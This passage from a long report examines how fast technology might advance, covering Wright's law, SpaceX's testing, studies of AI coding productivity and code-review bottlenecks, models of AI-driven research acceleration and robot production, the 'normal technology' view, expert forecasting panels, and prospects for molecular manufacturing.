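That result makes a large difference to a forecast. At their past pace, solar panel costs halved about every 5.7 years. Suppose a government had doubled the growth of production:

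- If experience caused the whole fall in cost, the halving time would have dropped to 2.9 years.
- If experience caused half of it, the halving time would have dropped to 3.8 years.
- If experience caused none of it, the halving time would have stayed at 5.7 years.

The split may be different for solar panels than for wartime goods, but a prediction based on Wright's law alone will probably overestimate the effect of a big order.

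The study measured cost, not time, but practice can also shorten production. American shipyards cut the average time to build a Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, from about eight months to about six weeks. But they were repeating a design that already worked. Nobody can get this kind of practice with fusion plants until someone has built one, and even then a country might build only a few each decade.

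### Building, breaking and rebuilding

If a project can tolerate losing prototypes, its engineers can learn from failures before production begins. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is the usual example. It builds a vehicle, flies it, finds out what failed and changes the next one. Its first rocket, the small Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008.

The method replaces a few long cycles with many short ones. A team that needs two versions and spends a year on each will finish in two years. A team that needs six versions but spends three months on each will finish in a year and a half, despite making more mistakes. The second team would be slower than the first if each cycle took five months, as it might when a factory has to make a new part or regulators have to investigate a crash. The method is also unsuitable when a failure could kill patients or contaminate a town.

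The best evidence on SpaceX concerns cost. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) estimates what the Falcon 9 rocket would have cost if NASA had developed it. The agency's cost model gave $4.0 billion using its traditional methods and $1.7 billion using a more commercial approach. SpaceX had spent about $300 million on Falcon 9, plus $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1, which contributed to the larger rocket. NASA verified SpaceX's figures.

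NASA later used SpaceX's early results and other information to revise the estimates behind this apparent tenfold saving. Scientific American's *NASA Figures Show That Commercial Rocket Costs Less Than Half as Much* gives the new figures as $1.4 billion for the traditional approach and $443 million for the commercial one. That is a saving of between three and four times, still very large for a rocket that worked. NASA found it hard to say exactly what caused the saving. A small workforce, a fixed-price contract or making parts in-house may have mattered more than quick testing.

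NASA's comparison covers only costs, so it doesn't show how much time SpaceX saved. Musk wrote that Falcon 9 took four and a half years from a blank sheet to its first launch, which was in June 2010. NASA's Space Launch System took twelve years from its authorisation in 2010 to its first flight in 2022. This suggests that SpaceX was faster, but it doesn't show by how much, because the Space Launch System is a much bigger rocket and used NASA's established methods for carrying crews.

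SpaceX has also missed its own dates by wide margins. In April 2011 it expected to launch Falcon Heavy, a rocket made from three Falcon 9 boosters, in 2013. The rocket flew in February 2018, so a wait of about two years became nearly seven. In 2006 the company agreed with NASA to fly its first cargo demonstration in 2008, but flew it in December 2010. SpaceX's past launch dates are a better basis for forecasting its next rocket than its announcements, and they already include the benefit of its methods.

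### Adding people to a late project

Managers often respond to a delay by hiring. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The existing team has to take time from its own work to teach the newcomers. More people also need more coordination. Doubling a team from four programmers to eight raises the number of pairs who may need to talk from six to 28. Some tasks can't be divided at all, so extra people don't speed them up.

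Suppose four programmers are working on a project and a manager adds four more. In the first month, the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the original team's time. After that, all eight work, but each loses a fifth of their time to coordination.

| Time left without new staff | Time left with four new staff |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.2 months |
| 3 months | 2.6 months |
| 1 month | 1.3 months |

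Hiring helps a lot if the manager does it early, and causes a delay if the manager waits until the last month.

This rule might not apply to AI agents. An agent can read a project's files in minutes, so the team spends little time training it. A company can start a hundred copies in the morning and stop them at night without hiring or dismissing anyone. An agent can also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as a full-time employee. OpenAI's small Jalapeño team benefited from this by having its agents work overnight. In the example above, four extra workers who needed no training or coordination would halve the remaining time, even in the last month.

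But someone has to decide what each agent should do and check the result. Much of what an experienced engineer knows about a project is not in its files, such as why the team rejected an obvious solution two years ago. An agent that lacks this knowledge may produce work that looks finished but isn't. The team then spends its time checking the agents' work instead of training new staff, and this checking continues beyond the first month.

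### Are programmers faster with AI?

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI speeds up programming. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read). They listed 246 tasks of their own, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

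This became one of the best-known results on AI and productivity, but it applied to people who already knew their code very well, using tools that are now far out of date. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a larger trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company. The average gain was 26%, mostly among junior staff, with little or none for senior developers who were familiar with their code. The two trials are therefore more compatible than they appear from their headline figures.

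METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

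METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Some people also ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to record how long a task had taken.

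Other methods produce much larger estimates of the gains, but the evidence is weaker. METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 work sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain. Epoch AI applied a similar method to OpenAI's public code for its Codex agent and found that, on a small but growing share of days, contributors completed work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided.

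METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Both answers can be right, because some of the tasks done faster with AI may be ones that people would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an attractive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but might never have bothered with it otherwise. A project's schedule depends on the tasks the project needs, so the value estimate is the better guide.

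Even that figure may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly people misjudged their speed in 2025, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### From faster programmers to finished software

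Projects usually need a team to finish something, so the whole team's output matters more than the time each task takes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of all the tools, including agents that work on their own.

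| Measure | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (new versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at nearly every step towards a finished product. If releases stayed the same size, 1.3 times as many would cut the development time of a one-year version to a little over nine months. That saving is useful, but much smaller than someone would expect from the number of lines of code.

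Demirer and his colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI output substitutes for human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all. Consider a single stage of work in which code and human effort have equal weight:

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

If the amount of code and human effort both start at 1, increasing the amount of code to 2.8 while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.24. An infinite amount of code would raise it only to 1.26. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the full model has several stages, but the limit is like the one in Amdahl's law.

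The study can't measure software quality well, and it leaves out most programs that companies write for their own use. The researchers found more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in total use of new apps. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, at Harvard, studied data from 700 firms from 2021 to March 2026, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* ("AI coding agents produce more code"). Firms that adopted AI wrote 30% more code, but the number of issues they resolved, which the researchers used to measure finished work, didn't rise significantly. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time to review and merge a change rose from about 7 days to 10.5.

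*Queue & AI* (2026) is about how faster programmers can slow a team down. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and can review 12, so it finishes 10. With AI it writes 20, but it can still review only 12. The backlog grows by eight a week, and after ten weeks a new change waits nearly seven weeks for review. If a quarter of the AI-written changes also fail review, the team finishes only nine a week, fewer than before it had AI.

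Companies that sell tools for managing software report similar patterns, though they profit when customers want these problems fixed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros AI's finding that teams with high AI use merged 98% more changes and completed 21% more tasks, while reviews took 91% longer. CircleCI, which runs automatic tests on new code, recorded 59% more activity, but O'Reilly reports that the typical team got 7% less through to the main version of its software. These sources agree that finished work rose much less than the amount of code, but they disagree about whether it rose a little or not at all, perhaps because they define finished work differently and because teams that adopt AI early differ from the rest.

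All of this evidence comes from a period when AI wrote much of the work but checked little of it. In March 2026, 80% of the firms in the Harvard data used some AI review, but AI carried out only 10.8% of reviews. Better models could shorten the queue by making fewer mistakes and by checking each other's work. In the calculation above, if AI doubled the team's review capacity to 24 changes a week and a quarter of them still failed, the team would finish 18 a week instead of nine.

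However, copies of one model may be less useful as reviewers than the same number of people. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will together miss about 1%. If two copies of a model always miss the same faults, together they will still miss 10%. Automatic tests would help, as would using reviewers built on different models and asking people to check only the riskiest changes.

On physical projects, AI agents can't do much of the work that lacks staff. When vaccine factories were short of trained workers in 2020, officials asked for 16 military staff to help with quality control at two sites, and arranged faster visas for technicians who could install and test foreign equipment. An AI agent could have written the visa applications and perhaps guided a less experienced technician through the installation, but the factory would still have needed a person on site to install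 the equipment.

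## How fast would technology advance if AI did most research?

The speed-ups measured so far come from AI that helps people, who still make most of the plans and check most of the results. AI companies are now trying to build systems that could do research with little human help. People who expect them to succeed disagree widely about what would follow.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published in Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra offers a way to compare their views. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in physical fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. How many years of progress would these fields then make in each calendar year, measured at their average pace over the last 20 years or so?

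| View | Years of old progress per calendar year | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No takeoff | About one, or slightly more | AI makes research modestly faster, or only stops it from slowing down |
| Slow takeoff | Rises over a few years until the world is unrecognisable | AI has to automate physical work, including chipmaking, before its progress feeds on itself |
| Fast takeoff | Little change at first, then centuries within months, weeks or days | AI improves its own software until it is far beyond human ability, then turns to physical technology |

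Even the "slow" view implies very fast progress by ordinary standards. If technology advanced ten times faster than it has historically, a technology that would have taken 30 years would arrive in three, provided that its own field sped up as much as the average. Cotra suspects that many of the people who expect human-level AI soon but aren't worried about it think the physical world will change slowly afterwards.

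### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that technology would probably advance at least ten times as fast. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls tenfold each year while the computing power available grows 2.5-fold. This growth has little effect while AI contributes little to research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort grows almost as fast as AI research effort.

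To convert effort into progress, they use a standard formula from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = constant × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

Here A is the level of technology, measured by how productive the economy is, and S is research effort. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplication. If twice as many researchers work at once, some repeat each other's work, so progress speeds up by only 68%.

The exponent −2.4 reflects how ideas get harder to find, and is based on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that research effort rose roughly 20-fold between 1930 and recent years while the pace of technological progress stayed about the same, presumably because researchers find the easy ideas first. With these exponents, each time technology doubles, it takes about nine times as much effort to keep up the same pace. The steady trends that forecasters extend may therefore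 result from a large increase in effort that happened to offset a large increase in difficulty.

The formula shows how much effort a tenfold pace would need:

1. Progress is steady when growing effort exactly offsets growing difficulty, so that 0.75 × growth of S = 2.4 × growth of A. With effort growing 4% a year, technology grows 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. A century of this makes the economy about 3.5 times as productive.
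2. To make progress ten times faster at once, S^0.75 has to rise tenfold. Effort therefore has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5.
3. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast too, so effort has to grow by 40% a year to keep up. Over ten years that is a factor of 1.4^10, or about 29.
4. Together, a century of progress in a decade needs 21.5 × 29, or about 620 times today's effort by the end.

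The result depends somewhat on how the growth compounds. A century of 4% growth multiplies effort by 50, not 29, and using 50 in the last step gives about 1,100.

Either number is much smaller than what MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. In their conservative case, AI matches human research effort only after power shortages have stopped companies from training larger models, AI doesn't speed up its own development, and other trends are slower than today. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which they calculate would produce more than 300 years of progress. Solving the same formula with continuous growth gives about 280 years. Even a 3,000-fold increase would be enough for a century of progress.

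The century of progress is an average across fields, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it could happen with no progress at all in medicine or particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced enough. It might therefore not bring a fusion reactor any closer. Their argument also fits poorly with their formula, which measures technology by productivity, because a better theorem raises productivity only when somebody uses it to make something. Cotra counts only physical technologies, so a tenfold pace is harder to reach by her measure.

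### Could AI multiply its own research effort?

The conservative case leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, producing better AI that speeds it up further. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examine this feedback loop. The group includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

The speed of progress depends largely on the returns to research effort, or r. If r is above 1, each improvement in AI adds more research effort than the next improvement requires, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the acceleration fades. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

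For the whole economy, the exponents above give an equivalent number of 0.75 / 2.4, or only 0.31. So AI software might accelerate itself, but technology in general probably couldn't without a large supply of outside effort. In the century-in-a-decade model, AI provides that effort.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field help research in others, and economic growth helps pay for more research. If AI does all software research and just 5% of research elsewhere, growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't be infinite, so the model must stop applying before then, but it suggests that automating even a small share of research outside software could matter a lot.

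Chan and colleagues list several things that could slow the loop, including shortages of computing power and data, tasks that AI can't do, and training runs that can take three months or more. They also concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientists would still need time to run experiments, build supply chains and comply with regulations.

### Far outside the evidence

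Bloom and his colleagues studied a period in which research effort rose about 20-fold. The conservative case applies their result to a ten-million-fold rise. People who use this model to argue that the past pace is no longer a reliable guide are therefore also extrapolating, far beyond the range the study covered.

MacAskill and Moorhouse test how much this matters with a different formula, in which the pace of progress rises with the logarithm of research effort. Each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the pace. This could happen if researchers first share out the work that is easy to divide and are then left mostly waiting for experiments that must run one after another.

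The two formulas give the same result for hiring a few more researchers today. The table shows their results for larger increases, leaving out the fact that ideas are getting harder to find.

| Increase in research effort | Pace under the original formula | Pace under the logarithmic formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.6 times today's | 2.7 times today's |
| 1,000 times | 178 times today's | 6.2 times today's |
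| 10 million times | 178,000 times today's | 13 times today's |

Progress would reach thirteen times today's pace only in the final year of the decade. If effort grew fivefold every year, the average over the decade would be about seven times today's pace, giving 70 years of progress rather than more than a century. Adding back the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would lower this further. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their case is no longer clear under this formula.

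Economists struggle to tell from history which formula is right, because effort and difficulty rose together. This makes it hard to separate the effect of adding researchers from the effect of running out of easy ideas. One piece of evidence favours the optimists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites research suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication arises because the ablest people become researchers first, so later recruits are less able on average. Copies of an AI model are equally able, so AI research might show less of this apparent duplication.

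### Steps that have to follow one another

The economist Phil Trammell, who suggested the logarithmic formula to MacAskill and Moorhouse, has since developed the objection behind it. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by building a second identical factory. But if two research teams write the same paper, the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different tasks, have people do them at the same time, and combine the results.

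Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, written for Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling to the usual models:

effective research effort = whichever is smaller, the effort available or the effort that can usefully work at once

Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers worked on it, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to think of improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

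Suppose the factory needs five rounds of improvement, each with two months of design followed by four months of installation and testing. That takes 30 months. If AI makes the design work instant, it takes 20 months, and a million more AI engineers wouldn't save another day. This is the limit that incompressible time places on any project, but in Trammell's model better technology can raise the ceiling. What happens next depends on how fast it rises:

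- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, progress explodes as the usual models predict.
- If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Nobody knows which of these is right. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually held back progress in the past, so past data contain little information about the ceiling. Researchers could learn more by giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents for a fixed time and seeing when adding agents stops making a difference.

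AI agents need little training, so they should be easier to coordinate than people. But copies of one model tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Using more varied models would reduce this problem, but it would not shorten the time it takes to install a new machine.

### Could robots and simulators raise the ceiling?

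An accurate simulation of the robot factory would let engineers test many changes at once without stopping production. If it replaced three of the five rounds, the 20 months would fall to eight. If better robots then cut installation and testing from four months to one per round, the total would fall to two months, a fifteenth of the original 30.

But somebody has to develop the simulator and the robots first. A simulator also needs data from real tests, which Boeing lacked for the T-7A's ejection seat.

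MacAskill and Moorhouse expect researchers to find ways around slow experiments. If AI made thinking almost free, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to planning the most informative experiments and analysing the results. Scientists could also reuse old data, and companies would have a strong incentive to build more laboratories, move people into experimental work and eventually replace them with robots.

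All of this would help, but how much is hard to say. In the imaginary biomedical project described earlier, making thinking 100 times faster only cut the total time from three years to one. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, says the effect on a field depends on three things: how many of its research tasks AI does, how productive AI is at them, and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. Jones's model is meant to apply to anything from cancer drugs to software design, but nothing in it implies that the speed-up would be the same in both.

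*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought calls a rough note, describes what might happen if robots could build more robots as well as run experiments. It divides the process into three stages.

| Stage | What changes | Forethought's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI directs human workers | Workers get constant advice, firms are better run, and people move from office work to manual work | About 10 times today's physical output |
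| Robot factories | Robots build robots and the factories that make them | The number of robots doubles in about a year at first |
| Very small machines | Tiny machines build other products, including copies of themselves | Doubling in days or weeks |

The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Forethought estimates a doubling time of one year, based partly on American manufacturers, whose yearly output is worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment. If they produced only buildings and equipment, they could double their stock in about two years, and good AI management might cut that to about one.

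Forethought also considers a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but for the stock to double that quickly, companies would have to build factories in weeks instead of a year or two. Forethought therefore estimates a doubling time of about a year here as well. The estimate of days or weeks is based on how fast animals reproduce. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in six weeks and fruit flies in days.

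Growth would accelerate if robots became cheaper to make as their numbers rose. Suppose the number of robots doubles every year at first, and that after every three doublings robots cost half as much to make and their number doubles twice as fast. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the next three take nine months, and so on. These times add up to six years, so on paper the number of robots becomes infinite at the end of year six. In reality, shortages of land, metals or energy would slow growth before then, if people allowed it to get that far.

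This calculation depends on Wright's law. In wartime factories, experience caused only about half the fall in costs. If the same were true of robots, and other progress did not speed up, each halving would take six doublings and the six years would become twelve. Forethought's main conclusion seems more reliable than its dates. Forethought expects physical production to speed up later and more slowly than software, because companies can run millions of copies of a new model almost immediately but need years to build millions of robots.

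### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think these models neglect the slowest part of the process. They call AI a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. In their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they accept that such technologies can transform society. Narayanan expects AI to do so over "decades, not months or years", he said in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*.

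Narayanan restated the argument in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He divides a technology's progress into four stages: better methods, useful products, early adoption, and adaptation, when organisations change how they work. The last stage takes decades and, he says, has hardly begun for AI, even in software.

Factories took about 40 years to adapt to electricity. Their owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the building around an assembly line, which also required new ways of training and employing workers.

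The talk gives several reasons to expect the same of AI. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, alongside deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, the job would be only 1.5 times faster. In Narayanan's tests, models became much more accurate over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan also points to clinical trials, which already take most of a new drug's development time.

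The case is stronger for the date when a technology becomes widespread than for the date when it first works, because a company could build an AI-designed reactor long before the rest of the economy had adapted to AI. But laboratories, construction firms and regulators also have to change. The history of electricity may be a poor guide to how long that will take, since AI can help people redesign a factory and an electric motor couldn't.

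Narayanan also says the claim holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly builds better versions of itself. He doubts that this would lead straight to superintelligence, because AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers, which creative research lacks. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor published evidence from two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

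R&D World lists the limits of a study in which AI agents wrote research papers. The sample was small, the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and the agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth reporting. The researchers could not fully test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic restricts its use for advanced AI research. They also disclosed that some of them were publicly committed to the view that rapid self-improvement isn't imminent.

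More recent evidence is mixed. In his July talk, Narayanan said that AI seemed nowhere near the great creative leaps of human science. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis four months later counts against that, although a computer could check the proof, and his argument would predict success on problems of that kind. METR's November results are harder to reconcile with his argument, because they showed models also improving on tasks that are hard to check.

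Critics think the comparison with past technologies fails altogether. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AI. If a model can't do some job, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. That is a reason to expect AI to learn more jobs, but it doesn't show how quickly regulators will let AI do them or how long drug trials will take.

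Some people building AI accept part of Narayanan's case. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that capabilities take time to spread, and that today's AI could have a much greater economic effect even if it never improved, according to Outlook India's *AI’s Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026). Both points are compatible with rapid progress in research.

### What do forecasting panels expect?

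According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel for numerical forecasts. The panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

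In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Experts thought AI's effect on society by 2040 was most likely to resemble that of electricity (35%), but gave a 24% chance that it would be on the scale of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be as important as the rise of humans. Both groups had raised their expectations since the previous summer.

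Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on a later survey. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year recently, and gives a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. A century of progress in a decade would mean productivity growth of about 12.5% a year, so most of these experts don't seem to expect anything like it in 2050, even with very capable AI. Their answers are still compatible with a burst of faster growth that ends before then.

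METR and the institute also asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would become at least three times faster for two years before 2029. The median probabilities were 20% and 8%, respectively. When asked to suppose that AI could beat people at month-long, open-ended research projects, the groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. This suggests that they disagreed mainly about whether AI would gain that ability.

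The experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the physical world. The experts gave a median chance of more than 18% to each of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters put each one below 0.5%. A gap remained even when both groups supposed that AI progress became ten times faster, partly because superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to hinder such changes. This fits Cotra's suspicion that the real disagreement is about what happens after AI can do the research.

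The panel has underestimated progress in AI itself. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. These experts may therefore expect AGI too late. But underestimating AI's progress on a programming test doesn't show that they have also underestimated how fast factories and hospitals will change.

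One of the panel's most quoted results came from a badly worded question. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description as the best match. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A forecast of the panel's vote can differ from the probability of the outcome. For example, someone who sees a 70% chance of obviously rapid progress and a 30% chance of obviously slow progress should think it most likely that nearly 100% of the panel will choose "rapid". *Introducing LEAP* notes that the institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

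Critics also objected that even the slow description included a lot of progress, such as AI that could do about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs and household robots that could make coffee. Panellists who expected less progress still had to choose the slow description. The growth forecasts for 2050 depend on descriptions of AI progress by 2030, so a forecast for "slow" AI isn't a forecast for a world in which AI stops improving.

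## Has AI changed the outlook for molecular manufacturing and fusion power?

For decades, forecasters have said that molecular manufacturing and fusion power were decades away. Supporters of both technologies now say they are close. Supporters of molecular manufacturing credit AI, while fusion companies mainly credit new magnets and, to a lesser extent, simulation and AI. The two technologies stalled for different reasons, so there is no reason to expect AI to help them equally.

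### How would proteins lead to molecular factories?

Living cells already build with atomic precision. A ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, joins amino acids one after another in the order that a gene specifies. In 1981 the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that people who could design their own proteins could make machines that build other things in a similar way. The path has roughly four stages:

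1. Chemists design proteins that fold into chosen shapes.
2. They combine these proteins into machines that hold reactive molecules in the right positions, so that only the intended bond forms.
3. The machines make parts from stiffer materials than protein, and engineers use these parts to build better machines. They repeat this for several generations.
4. Vast numbers of the final machines work side by side and pass their products to larger machines, which assemble objects up to metres across.

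In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler stresses that the machines would hold molecules in place and let ordinary chemistry form the bond, rather than pick up single atoms. They would position the molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. Their small size could also make them fast, since an arm ten million times shorter than a factory robot's, moving at the same speed, completes ten million times as many strokes per second.

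In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029, as the physicist Richard Jones recalls in *The slow road to digital matter*. In 2026 the AI forecast looks reasonable, but nobody has built anything like the molecular machines that Kurzweil expected to come first.

### What did AI unblock?

Drexler blames forty years of disappointing progress on the first stage. A small protein might have 100 amino acids of 20 kinds, which allows about 10^130 different chains, and hardly any of them fold into a given shape. Designers used to search for a suitable chain with approximate physics, and many of the proteins they made didn't fold as planned. Drexler says this obstacle has now "melted away", thanks to structure predictors such as AlphaFold and to diffusion models, which generate new designs. A typical design now goes like this:

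1. A diffusion model, trained to remove noise from known protein structures, starts with randomly placed points and gradually turns them into a plausible protein backbone. The designer can require features such as a pocket for a particular molecule.
2. A second network proposes amino-acid chains that should fold into that backbone.
3. A structure predictor checks each chain, and the designer discards those that it expects to fold differently.
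4. A laboratory orders DNA for the best candidates, and bacteria make the proteins for testing.

Researchers can now design some working parts this way. In 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington published enzymes, designed with AI, that break a common type of chemical bond in several steps. In the enzymes the group examined, the backbones matched the designs to within 0.1 nanometres on average, the precision Drexler asks for. In 2022 the group published designed proteins that fit together as an axle and a ring. The ring could sit at several angles on the axle, but nothing drove it to rotate.

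Drexler has therefore named the missing piece and explained how AI supplied it. However, neither of these results reaches the second stage. Molecules drift into the enzymes, which then break a bond. A molecular factory needs machines that add each molecule to a growing product at a chosen position, with very few mistakes. If a machine places 99% of molecules correctly, it has a 37% chance of placing 100 in a row without an error, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of placing 1,000. Cells check for mistakes and discard faulty parts, and a factory would have to do something similar.

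Drexler accepts that a long chain of developments remains, but says that "Design will again be the bottleneck, and AI will again set the pace." This claim is the weakest part of the argument. Protein design suited AI because models could learn from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had collected over fifty years, whereas no such archive exists for machines that nobody has built.

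Drexler replies that existing software for simulating the motion of atoms can easily model the machinery. That may be true of parts that only hold or turn. But the standard programs don't simulate bonds forming or breaking, so modelling the assembly step requires slower calculations based on quantum mechanics. A surrogate model could speed those up, but somebody would still have to build the machine to check them.

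### Why was progress so slow?

Jones sorts the explanations into political, practical and conceptual ones. How much AI can help depends on which is right.

Many supporters of molecular manufacturing prefer the political explanation, that a conservative scientific establishment feared disruption and steered money towards ordinary materials research. Drexler complains that people hijacked the word "nanotechnology" to fund work on inert materials. Jones finds this unconvincing. Senior scientists have influence, but proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a great way to advance a career. The bad-tempered debates of the early 2000s also took place mainly in the United States and did not bind researchers in other countries. Jones asks why China hasn't developed the technology by now if it is easy.

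The practical explanation is that Drexler and his followers, who worked mostly on theory, underestimated how hard it would be to make their ideas work. Jones says many experimental scientists outside the United States came to this view, although they found the ideas exciting. In 2005 Jones identified six practical challenges and the research needed to overcome them, and has seen little progress on them since.

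The conceptual explanation is that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology. His later machines apply mechanical engineering to chemistry, with stiff parts that work rather like gears and robot arms. Inside a cell, by contrast, random collisions with water molecules constantly jostle every part, surfaces stick together, and the water's viscosity stops a part almost as soon as the push on it ends. Cells exploit these conditions. Their parts drift until they meet and fit together, and their proteins do work by changing shape.

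Jones points out that progress has come from approaches that draw on how cells work. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on molecular motors. Ned Seeman founded DNA nanotechnology, in which researchers specify a structure digitally and strands of DNA assemble themselves into it. This works only in a limited range of materials. The particles that carried messenger RNA in the Covid-19 vaccines also assemble themselves.

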